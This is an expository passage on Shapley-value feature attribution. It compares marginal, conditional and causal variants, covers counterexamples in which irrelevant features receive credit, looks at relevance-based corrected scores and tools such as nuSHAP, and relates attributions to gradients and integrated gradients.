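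Someone who wants to know which input the program reads may not mind this difference. But the scores can also differ because of arbitrary details of how a model behaves where there is no data. Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, studies a case where x1 follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and x2 is 1 if x1 is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the output is x1 when x1 is negative and twice x1 when it is positive. Three models can reproduce this perfectly on real inputs:

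- The formula x1 + x1·x2, which continues each line into the impossible region.
- A decision tree that splits on x2 first, which stays flat in the impossible region.
- A decision tree that splits only on x1.

At x1 = −2, all three models predict −2. Rozenfeld's formulas give x2 a marginal score of about +0.30 in the first model and −0.90 in the second. In the third, x2 scores zero because the tree never uses it. The first two models both use x2 and give the same output for every possible input, but their scores imply that x2 raised the output in one and lowered it in the other. More data wouldn't resolve this difference, because no real input can fall in the region where the models differ.

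Rozenfeld still prefers the marginal version and regards extrapolation as a practical problem with practical remedies. His own remedy is to compute marginal scores separately within groups of rows where mixing feature values causes little trouble. The groups have different baselines, and he credits the difference to whichever feature causes the other. He applied this to about 680,000 French motor insurance policies, where young drivers rarely have the best claims ratings. He computed the scores separately for each age and credited the differences in baseline to age. Among drivers with the best ratings, the ordinary marginal score of the rating was about the same at every age, whereas the new score varied strongly with age. The new scores can't be checked against a known right answer, but they avoid most of the unrealistic combinations of age and rating.

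### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues hold that neither version is right in general, and they illustrate this with one example from credit and one from biology. They call marginal scores "true to the model", because these show how the model's output responds to its inputs, and conditional scores "true to the data", because these also reflect how the features vary together.

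In the credit example, they trained a logistic regression model to predict defaults on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal score and by conditional score, then went down each ranking, setting features to their average values one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This almost follows from the definition, because in such a model, measured in log odds, a feature's marginal score is exactly the change caused by setting it to its average. The conditional ranking included some features with little or no weight in the model, so changing them had little or no effect on the prediction.

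The biology example used measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They trained a Lasso model, a kind of linear regression that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only a few of several correlated genes. The model may therefore give no weight to a gene that affects the response and use a correlated gene instead. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 chosen genes than ranking by marginal scores, because conditional scores share credit among correlated genes.

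Biologists may not need conditional scores. Chen and colleagues also trained an Elastic Net, a similar regression that spreads weight over correlated genes, and its marginal scores worked about as well. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. Sharing credit among correlated genes helped here because the Lasso had dropped true causes, but it doesn't identify causes, since a gene that merely varies with a true cause would also get a share.

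Frye and colleagues tested more directly whether conditional scores reflect the data. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They then trained a new forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and calculated how much each feature added to accuracy on average. These results agreed with the original forest's conditional scores, averaged over the data. Frye and colleagues also proved that as a model's predictions approach the true probabilities of the outcomes, its conditional payoffs approach the true probabilities given only the known features. If the model is inaccurate, its conditional scores still show which features help someone guess its output, but that may have little to do with the real outcome.

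Rozenfeld rejects the compromise and calls the conditional version "fundamentally flawed". He shows that with two features, each conditional score is the average of the scores from two opposite causal assumptions. In the example of f = x1, if x1 causes x2, x1 should come first, and the scores are 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2. If x2 causes x1, x2 should come first, and the scores are 0.1 and 0.4. The averages are 0.3 and 0.2, which are the conditional scores. In his view, the conditional version therefore treats a correlation as causation in both directions at once.

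The calculation is correct, but it is an objection only to reading the scores as causal effects. A conditional score can also be read as a measure of information, which requires no assumption about causes. An output of 1 is more likely when we know that x2 = 1. But the conditional score can't support the claim that the model would have responded to a change in x2.

### Causal and asymmetric versions

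If researchers know something about how the features affect one another, they can use that knowledge explicitly. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* compares two ways of doing this, both from 2020.

The asymmetric version keeps the conditional payoffs but averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. It therefore gives up the symmetry axiom. The causal version, which Bucur helped to develop, averages over all orders but changes the payoff to

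v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Janzing and colleagues used the same notation for a different intervention. In their version, the marginal one, the intervention changes some of the numbers entered into the program and leaves the other inputs alone. In the causal version, it changes features in the world, so the features they affect change as well. For example, if humidity depends on temperature, raising the temperature changes only the temperature input in the marginal version, but it also changes humidity in the causal version.

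For f = x1 at (1,1), the scores of x1 and x2 then depend on why the inputs agree 90% of the time:

| Version | x2 causes x1 | x1 causes x2 | Something else causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Conditional | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.2 |
| Causal | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Asymmetric | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.3 and 0.2 |

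The causal version credits x2 only if changing x2 in the world would change x1, and through it the output. Bucur also divides each contribution into a direct effect, from the feature's own place in the model, and an indirect effect, from its influence on other features. If x2 causes x1, all of x2's 0.2 is indirect. The asymmetric version gives more credit to root causes, but if something else causes both features, it favors neither order, and x2 gets credit for a mere correlation.

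The differences can be large. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) simulates a variable G that affects the outcome partly through another variable, D, and reports how much of the variation in the outcome each variable explains. G's share is 0.11 in the marginal version, 0.25 in the conditional version and 0.48 in the asymmetric version, while D's share falls from 0.66 to 0.50 to 0.26. Whether G or D looks more important therefore depends on the version, although the total variation explained is 0.88 in all of them. *RelShap* (2026) similarly moves credit from features to the other features that determine them. If a linear model uses both x1 and a second feature calculated from x1, half of the second feature's marginal score moves to x1.

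These methods need causal knowledge that researchers often don't have, though a partial causal order of the features can be enough. In Bucur's example of predicting bicycle rentals, the long-term trend comes first, then the season, then the weather. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to infer the causal structure from the data with a standard search algorithm, then estimates the strength of the effects. Any mistakes in the inferred structure carry over into the scores.

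Kumar and colleagues see this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation. Rozenfeld replies that leaving out causal assumptions doesn't avoid them, because the conditional version relies on hidden ones. His reply is reasonable if the goal is to learn the effects of changing features in the world, and stated assumptions are at least easier to check. But someone who wants to know only what the program reads doesn't need causal assumptions.

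### The dispute since 2020

Kumar and colleagues called the choice between the marginal and conditional versions a "catch-22", and later work has mostly confirmed that both have serious problems. Blöbaum and Minorics, two of the three researchers who made the causal case for the marginal version in 2019, have since criticised it. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), they and Taufiq object that it depends on the model's behaviour outside the data, which may be irrelevant in practice. They also find conditional scores misleading because these depend too much on the distribution of the data. Their alternative still intervenes on the inputs but runs the model only where it is valid. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* reports that there is no consensus on which version to use, and derives a different compromise from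 a new set of axioms.

Most users get marginal scores. Jullum and colleagues, who favour the conditional version, report that almost all the packages they reviewed compute only the marginal one. Recent releases of TreeSHAP also use the marginal version by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). An older TreeSHAP mode uses the paths through the trees to approximate conditional scores, but Jullum and colleagues describe it as often severely biased, and it was no more accurate than Kernel SHAP in the ten-feature test by Aas and colleagues. The 2026 paper also notes that two packages that estimate conditional importance provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees, so users can't easily tell how much of a score is estimation error.

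People may also find conditional scores harder to understand. In a study described in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts compared several versions and rated the one that draws every missing feature separately as the clearest. That version also worsens the problem of impossible inputs. Sarpong and Commey recommend the marginal version for debugging and the conditional one for measuring predictive importance, and they ask that every paper reporting Shapley scores state which version it used.

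## Credit for features that cannot change the prediction

A feature can get credit for a prediction it cannot change, while the feature that determines the prediction gets none. This can happen even when features are independent, so that the marginal and conditional versions of Shapley values agree.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, set out to compare the SHAP software's estimates with exact Shapley values, which new algorithms could compute for some classifiers. They noticed that some irrelevant features, meaning features in no minimal sufficient set, had nonzero exact scores, while some relevant features scored zero. With Olivier Létoffé, they have since built these findings into a general case against SHAP scores and proposed a replacement.

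### A tree with two features

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the example of a regression tree that tests x1 first. If x1 = 1, the tree returns 1 without testing x2. If x1 = 0, it returns −1/2 when x2 = 0 and 3/2 when x2 = 1. The inputs are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

At (1,1) the output is 1, and x1 alone guarantees it. Changing x2 does nothing. The expected outputs are:

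| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| x1 only | 1 |
| x2 only | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 |

If x1 comes first, it raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, and x2 adds nothing. If x2 comes first, it raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4, and x1 then lowers it to 1. The score of x1 is the average of 1/4 and −1/4, which is 0. The score of x2 is the average of 0 and 1/2, which is 1/4, so x2 gets all the credit even though the tree doesn't read it for this input.

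Comparing the output with a single reference input doesn't reliably fix this, because the answer then depends on the reference:

| Reference input | Output there | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Starting from (0,1), only x1 differs from the explained input, so it gets the whole change. Starting from (0,0), x2 scores twice as much as x1, because switching on x2 alone raises the output from −1/2 to 3/2. The last row repeats the marginal scores, where x1 gets zero because it raises the output in one comparison and lowers it by the same amount in another.

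Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, generalize the tree by replacing −1/2 and 3/2 with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. At (1,1), the relevant feature then has a score of 0 and the irrelevant feature has a score of α, which can be as large as one likes.

### Students and their activities

*Explainability is Not a Game* has a more realistic example. A small college uses three features to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The features are whether she is an honours student, whether she comes from an urban household, and whether she studies humanities, arts or sciences. The model predicts 1 activity for every honours student. Among the others, it predicts 4 for arts students from non-urban households, 7 for arts students from urban households, and 0 for humanities and sciences students.

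For an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences, the model predicts 1. Her honours status guarantees this prediction, which could change only if that status changed. Yet when all twelve combinations of feature values are equally likely, her honours status has a Shapley score of 0, while her urban household scores 0.083 and her field of study scores −0.5.

The article then changes the model's two predictions for arts students outside the honours programme from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3. The same student's scores become 0.278 for honours status, 0.028 for the household and −0.222 for the field of study. Honours status moves from last place to first, although neither changed prediction applies to her, since she is an honours student and doesn't study arts. The change lowers the average prediction from 17/12 to 11/12, so her prediction of 1 goes from below average to above it.

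### How often it happens

*Explainability is Not a Game* also reports a survey of every function that takes four two-valued features and returns 0 or 1, leaving out the two constant functions. That makes 65,534 functions. The survey counted how many had various mismatches between Shapley scores and relevance:

| Mismatch | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | over 99% |
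| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring signs | over 55% |
| An irrelevant and a relevant feature have nonzero scores of the same sign | over 55% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all, ignoring signs | 1.9% |
| Every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant one doesn't | none |

The last mismatch, the one in the two trees, occurs only when outputs or features have more than two values, at least among functions this small.

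These are shares of functions, not of predictions. A function with four features has 16 inputs, and a mismatch at one of them is enough to count the function. With two features, there are 14 non-constant functions. Eight of them (57%), the variants of AND and OR, give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score for at least one input, but this happens at only 16 of the 56 combinations of function and input (29%). The survey also weights all functions equally, whereas trained models are not a random sample of functions.

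Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show that mismatches also occur in large functions. One of their constructions uses two functions, where the second outputs 1 whenever the first does and in some other cases too. A new feature acts as a switch that selects the first function at 0 and the second at 1. Take an input where the switch is 1 and both functions output 0. Turning the switch off never changes an output from 0 to 1, so fixing the switch is never needed to guarantee the 0, and the switch is irrelevant. But it has a positive score because the second function has the higher average. They prove similar results for most of the other mismatches. As features are added, their lower bounds on the number of affected functions shrink toward zero as a share of all functions, so the proofs show that examples exist at every size but not that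 they are common.

In one of their smaller examples, the model returns x1 if x3 is 0 and x2 if x3 is 1. At (1,1,1), x3 is relevant because x2 and x3 together guarantee the output, yet its Shapley score is zero. Learning that x3 = 1 lowers the expected output if only x1 = 1 is known and raises it by the same amount if only x2 = 1 is known, so the two effects cancel.

In the second example, the model outputs 1 if x4 is 1 and exactly two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1. At (1,1,1,1) the output is 0 whatever the value of x4, because the first three features are all 1. Each of those three scores about −0.12, while the irrelevant x4 scores 0.17, the largest in absolute value.

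### Smooth models

Létoffé and colleagues also give examples of models with continuous outputs. These respond to the possible objection that the earlier models are artificial, since averages of class labels may mean little and most real models return a continuous number.

In one example, both features are uniform between −1/2 and 3/2. The model returns x1 if x1 is at least 1/2. Otherwise it returns x2 − 2 if x2 is below 1/2, and x2 + 1 if x2 is at least 1/2. At (1,1) the output is 1, and with x1 = 1 it would be 1 whatever the value of x2. The expected output is 1/2 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x1 is known, 3/2 when only x2 is known, and 1 when both are known. The Shapley value is therefore 0 for x1 and 1/2 for x2.

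That model's output still jumps at x1 = 1/2. Their next example is Lipschitz continuous, which means that it has no jumps and its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input. This property matters to researchers who want models to be robust to small disturbances. Here too the output is 1 whenever x1 = 1, and the scores at (1,1) are 0 and α, for any nonzero α the designer chooses. They also sketch how to smooth out the remaining kinks by replacing the function in narrow strips with polynomials that match it at the edges and preserve its averages. The mismatch can therefore occur without whole-number outputs or sudden jumps.

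All of these functions are still hand-made, with outputs chosen so that contributions cancel exactly. In a trained model, a decisive feature would score exactly zero only by coincidence, but it could score close to zero, or lower than an irrelevant feature, without exact cancellation.

### Testing the argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A feature's score measures its influence on the prediction, and zero means no influence.
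2. Irrelevant features have no influence on the prediction, and relevant features have some.
3. In some models, irrelevant features have nonzero exact scores and relevant features score zero.

If all three are true, exact Shapley scores can mislead people about influence, and better estimation won't help.

The third premise is arithmetic, and anyone can check it on the two-feature tree.

For the first, Huang and Marques-Silva cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote in 2010 that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. This loosely describes the nullity axiom. The axiom doesn't apply to x2 in the tree, because learning x2 changes the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4. It also doesn't work in reverse, so a score of zero doesn't make x1 a null feature. The examples therefore violate no axiom, but they conflict with the plain meaning of "influence on the prediction",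 which is how many users understand the scores.

The second premise is only partly right, because an irrelevant feature may have counted against the outcome. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a high income or a clean payment record, and an applicant has a high income and a bad record. This is the OR function at (1,0), where her record is irrelevant but gets a score of −1/8. The negative score is informative because, with a bad record, her approval depends on her income alone.

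The same thing happens in any model whose output never falls when a feature rises. A feature at its lowest value can't help guarantee a positive decision, because if the other features guarantee that decision when this one is at its lowest, they also guarantee it when this one is higher. The feature is therefore irrelevant, and its score is zero or negative. Similarly, in the x4 example, an x4 of 0 would have guaranteed the output of 0, so the actual value of 1 worked against that output, and the positive score reflects this. Some of the mismatches in the survey therefore occur because Shapley scores can show that a feature's value worked against the output, while relevance can't.

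Opposition doesn't explain the two trees, though, because once x1 = 1, the value of x2 neither supports nor opposes the output. Defenders of the scores need a different reply there. The obvious one is that Shapley scores divide the gap between the output and the average output, and were never meant to explain the output by itself. In the tree, the gap is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, and x2 affects the average, which is 5/4 for inputs with x2 = 1 and 1/4 for inputs with x2 = 0. In the student example, changing the numbers for arts students leaves the student's prediction at 1 but changes its distance from the average, so it would be odd if the scores stayed the same.

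Huang and Marques-Silva answer that an irrelevant feature is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it, so no interpretation of the average can make it important. *Explainability is Not a Game* adds that predictions for inputs "essentially unrelated" to the one in question can determine how its features are ranked. It says the problem arises because the scores average over all subsets of known features and use the numerical values of the outputs.

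Both sides are right, but about different questions. x2 belongs in an explanation of how this prediction came to differ from the average, but not in an account of what the prediction depended on. Nothing on a chart of Shapley scores indicates that the scores answer the first question. The zero for x1 is harder to defend, even as an answer to that question. Learning x1 moves the expected prediction all the way to its actual value, whether or not x2 is already known. x1 scores zero only because learning it raises the expected prediction in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other.

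NeurIPS rejected the *Refutation* paper in 2023, and Huang and Marques-Silva recommend reading the public reviews. Létoffé and colleagues quote later work that acknowledges the criticisms but keeps using SHAP because of its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its role in discoveries published in leading journals. Other researchers suggest that experts in the subject check the results. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity doesn't establish rigour and that expert checks are error-prone for complex models. Neither a record of useful discoveries nor expert checking deals with the counterexamples, but such a record is relevant to how often the scores mislead in practice, which the counterexamples can't measure. Létoffé and colleagues also want scientists to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. That would be justified where researchers took the scores to show which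 features determined individual predictions. It would be less clearly justified where they used the scores only to suggest hypotheses and then tested these separately.

### A score that respects relevance

Létoffé and colleagues still use the Shapley value but change the payoff assigned to each set of features. The payoff is 1 if fixing those features guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. Fixing more features can't undo a guarantee, so in any order each feature contributes either 0 or 1. A feature's score is then the share of orders in which fixing it completes the guarantee.

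In the two-feature tree, {x1} and {x1, x2} are sufficient, and the other sets aren't. Whichever feature is added first, the set becomes sufficient when x1 is added, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. Honours status also scores 1 in both versions of the student example, and the other two features score 0.

A feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. If a feature completes the guarantee in some order, removing unneeded features from the resulting set leaves a minimal sufficient set that still contains it. Conversely, if a feature belongs to a minimal sufficient set, it completes the guarantee whenever only the rest of that set comes before it.

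Létoffé and colleagues also prove that the scores stay the same if the payoff is instead 1 for any set of features whose values can be changed to alter the output. Each score therefore measures a feature's contribution both to keeping the prediction and to changing it. Because the payoff depends only on whether outputs match, the method also works for classes with no numerical order, such as species.

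Shapley and Martin Shubik used this method in 1954 to measure the power of voters. It matches the example of the three-party parliament, where each party got credit for completing a majority. Other measures of voting power lead to other scores. Huang and colleagues describe one called formal feature attribution in their 2025 paper on rigorous importance scores. It is based on how often a feature occurs in the minimal sufficient sets. The Deegan–Packel index divides the credit equally among the minimal sets, then divides each set's share equally among its members.

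One function from the *Refutation* paper returns x1 AND x2 if x3 is 0. If x3 is 1, it returns x1 when x4 is 0 and x2 when x4 is 1. At (0,0,1,1) the output is 0, and the minimal sufficient sets are {x1, x2} and {x2, x4}.

| Feature | Ordinary Shapley score | Corrected score | Share of minimal sufficient sets | Deegan–Packel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −0.125 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| x2 | −0.333 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
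| x3 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x4 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The three scores based on sufficiency rank the features identically, and all give zero to x3, which is irrelevant. The ordinary scores give credit to x3 but none to x4, which is relevant.

### What the correction costs

The corrected scores add up to 1, not to the gap between the output and the average, and they are never negative. The applicant's bad payment record gets zero, the same as a feature the lender never looks at. The scores also don't reflect the size of an effect. In the two-feature tree, they are 1 and 0 whether changing x1 would move the output by a half or by a thousand.

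For numerical outputs, the scores also depend on the tolerance, the largest change in output that is ignored. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* sets it at 0.5 for the two-feature tree, but this is a slip, because 3/2 then counts as similar to 1, so x2 = 1 also guarantees the output and each feature scores 1/2. The scores of 1 and 0 require a tolerance below 0.5. At 1.5 or more, every change is ignored and both features score zero. Someone has to choose the tolerance, and that choice can determine whether a feature counts as relevant.

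Impossible inputs can also affect the scores, because a guarantee must cover them. Suppose a model outputs 1 for anyone who is at least 16 and has a driving licence, and nobody under 16 has one. For a licensed adult, the corrected scores are 1/2 each, because the licence guarantees the output only if age is known too. If the guarantee had to cover only possible people, the licence would be enough by itself, so it would score 1 and age would score 0. Impossible inputs also affect the marginal version, but only in proportion to their weight in an average, whereas here a single one can break a guarantee.

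The all-or-nothing payoff also gives no partial credit, so a set of features that rules out 999 of 1,000 ways to change the output gets the same payoff as the empty set. Huang and colleagues make this criticism of their own group's earlier work and propose a finer score based on contrastive explanations. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the output. They weight each one by the number of altered inputs it covers, then split that weight equally among its features.

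In their example with three features, fixing any two guarantees the output, so the corrected scores are 1/3 each. The contrastive explanations are also the three pairs, but they cover one, four and two altered inputs. These counts serve as weights. Splitting each weight equally between the two features in its pair, adding up each feature's shares, and dividing by the number of explanations gives scores of 5/6, 1/2 and 1. The third feature scores highest because fixing it blocks more of the ways to change the output.

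The finer score treats features as independent, and the number of contrastive explanations can grow exponentially. For one boosted-tree model, computing the finer score took an average of 493 seconds per explanation, compared with about a thousandth of a second for SHAP. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected score is NP-hard even for certain logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley scores are quick to compute exactly.

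A milder change makes the payoff the probability that the output stays similar when only the features in the set are known. In the tree, this gives x1 a score of 1/2 and x2 a score of 0. The existing SHAP software can estimate these scores with little extra work. Létoffé and colleagues tested the change on six small decision trees from their group's earlier counterexamples. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 inputs, and the modified version never did. For a model that outputs only 0 or 1, however, the new payoff is either the old one or 1 minus the old one, so all the mismatches in the survey of four-feature functions remain.

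### Comparing the rankings on real data

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, made the corrected score practical for larger models with a tool called nuSHAP. To test whether a set of features is sufficient for the prediction, nuSHAP searches a sample of inputs for one that matches the explained input on those features but gets a different prediction. If it finds none, it treats the set as sufficient, without proving that those features guarantee the prediction. It then estimates the scores by sampling random orders of the features.

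They compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tables of data and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. They explained 50 predictions for each table and 20 for MNIST. To make the comparison fair, they gave nuSHAP the same inputs that SHAP had generated.

The overlap between two rankings is a weighted sum of the shares of features they have in common among the top one, the top two and so on up to the top five, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. The weights add up to 31/32, so a perfect match scores 0.97, or 0.94 for the iris data, which have only four features. Rankings that have only their top feature in common score 0.69. Two random rankings of d features have an expected overlap of about 1.8/d, or 0.41 for iris.

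| Data set | Model | Features | Mean overlap, signed SHAP scores | Mean overlap, ignoring signs | Expected from random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| adult | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| spambase | Nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
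| connect-4 | Nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spectf | Nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| dna | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| clean1 | Boosted trees | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | Neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The table doesn't support Marques-Silva and colleagues' conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools. The overlap is high for iris and mux6, moderate for several others, and above the random level everywhere except MNIST. The researchers are also surprised that the overlap never reaches 1, which is impossible with these weights. The highest values for iris (0.94), mux6 (0.97) and corral (0.97) are perfect matches. The two tools do often disagree about the most important features, especially when there are many features.

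The disagreement doesn't show which tool is wrong. Marques-Silva and colleagues describe nuSHAP as guaranteed not to mislead, but in their papers "misleading" means that the scores fail to match relevance, so the guarantee follows from the definition. nuSHAP tests sufficiency only on the sample, which for MNIST averaged about 2,930 inputs for images of 784 pixels. A set of features can therefore pass as sufficient because the sample contains no counterexample. The corrected scores add up to 1, so the average pixel gets about 0.0013, which is less than the estimation error of 0.0015 that the settings allow. Some of the disagreement on MNIST may therefore be noise, and some of it throughout the table may come from errors in SHAP's own estimates.

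## Attribution scores and the effect of changing an input

Suppose a loan applicant learns that her income has a positive attribution and her age an attribution of zero. She may conclude that a higher income would raise her chances of approval and that being slightly older would not change them. Both conclusions are about the model's outputs for inputs close to hers. But a Shapley score compares her input with a baseline that may be far from it, and this comparison may give no information about the outputs for nearby inputs.

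### Slopes, local fits and integrated gradients

The gradient at the explained input consists of the output's slope with respect to each feature. If a feature's slope is 3, raising that feature by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03.

LIME estimates something similar without access to the model's formula. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, LIME makes many variations z of the input, runs the model f on each, and fits a simple linear model g by minimising

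sum over z of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²,

where the weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the input. For text, the variations leave out words, and for images they grey out patches. LIME usually selects a few features first and reports only their coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that for a linear model these coefficients are proportional to the gradient, although poor settings can make LIME miss important features.

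Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, objected to gradients because an output can rise with a feature and then level off. Their example equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the gradient gives the only feature no credit. Their alternative, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from the baseline r to the input x and adds up the slopes along the way:

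IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα.

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

Shapley values with a single reference input also credit each feature with the change in output when that feature moves from its baseline value to its actual one. They move the features one at a time and average over all orders, while integrated gradients move all the features together along a straight line. In economics, this straight-line rule is the Aumann–Shapley method of sharing costs. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) describes the method as an extension of the Shapley value to infinitely many players who each contribute a negligible amount.

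Integrated gradients and Shapley scores agree for linear models but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of x1 and x2, with a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,3). Integrated gradients give x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0, because x1 is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley scores are 1/2 each, because they average over both orders of changing the features, and the output rises only when the later feature changes. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

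Unlike gradients and LIME, these methods satisfy completeness. The relevant form of linearity is that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

| Method | What it measures | Complete | Linear in this sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope at the input | no | yes |
| LIME | Coefficients of a weighted linear fit | no | not in general |
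| Integrated gradients | Slopes added up from baseline to input | yes, for smooth enough models | yes |
| Shapley, marginal | Average effect of restoring the feature's actual value | yes | yes |
| Shapley, conditional | Average effect of learning the feature's value | yes | no, if features are dependent |

### One score, three slopes

With a single feature, completeness alone determines the score. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare three functions:

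| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 2x − x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.08 | 0.88 |

Every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 for all three functions, x, 3x − 2x² and 2x − x². This correctly describes the change in output when the feature goes from 0 to 1. But someone who wants to increase the output slightly from its value at 1 should raise the feature if the function is x and lower it if the function is 3x − 2x². If the function is 2x − x², a small change from 1 in either direction slightly lowers the output.

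The gradient distinguishes the three functions but can't explain why the output differs from the baseline. For 2x − x², the gradient is zero even though the feature accounts for the entire difference.

Conversely, the score can change while the slope stays the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model x1 − x2² and a person whose x2 is 4. The slope for x2 is then −8 whatever the population, so raising x2 lowers the output. If x2 is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, the average of x2² is 13 and the score of x2 is 13 − 16 = −3. If x2 is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the score is 28 − 16 = +12.

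*InstaSHAP* (2025) replies that SHAP measures a height and not a slope, so tests that compare it with gradients are ill-posed. That is a fair description of the scores. A feature's score doesn't show whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the prediction, and this isn't a defect in SHAP. But the reply doesn't help people who already use the scores to decide what to change.

### The impossibility theorem

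Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general. They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test about how the output changes when one feature moves within some distance δ of its current value while the others stay fixed. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attributions and may use any rule, including a randomized one, to choose between the hypotheses.

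Two numbers measure how good her rule is:

- Specificity is the probability that she accepts the null hypothesis when it is true, for whichever model makes this probability lowest.
- Sensitivity is the probability that she rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, again for the least favourable model.

A perfect rule has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. A rule that ignores the attributions and rejects the null hypothesis with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. The main theorem is that specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1 for any complete and linear attribution method and any rule based on its scores, so no such rule does better than guessing in this worst-case sense.

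The theorem assumes that the baseline gives some weight to values of the feature outside the neighbourhood being tested. A single training example there is enough. It also assumes that the class of possible models is able to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight lines outside it. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, can do this at moderate sizes.

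The proof builds two models that behave differently near the input but have the same scores. For a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, completeness and linearity make a feature's score equal to its function's value at the input minus the function's average over the baseline. Part of this average comes from points outside the neighbourhood of the input. Changing the slopes of the function's linear pieces there can give the score any value without affecting the model's behaviour near the input.

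For example, let the feature be 1, the baseline 0 and the neighbourhood 0.5 to 1.5. Model A returns x everywhere. Model B returns 3x up to 0.5 and 2 − x beyond that. Both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so both give the feature a score of 1, but A rises and B falls throughout the neighbourhood. A rule that uses only the score must reject "rising" with the same probability p for both models, so it is right about A with probability 1 − p and about B with probability p. Replacing 3x with 6 − 9x changes B's score to −5 without changing its behaviour in the neighbourhood.

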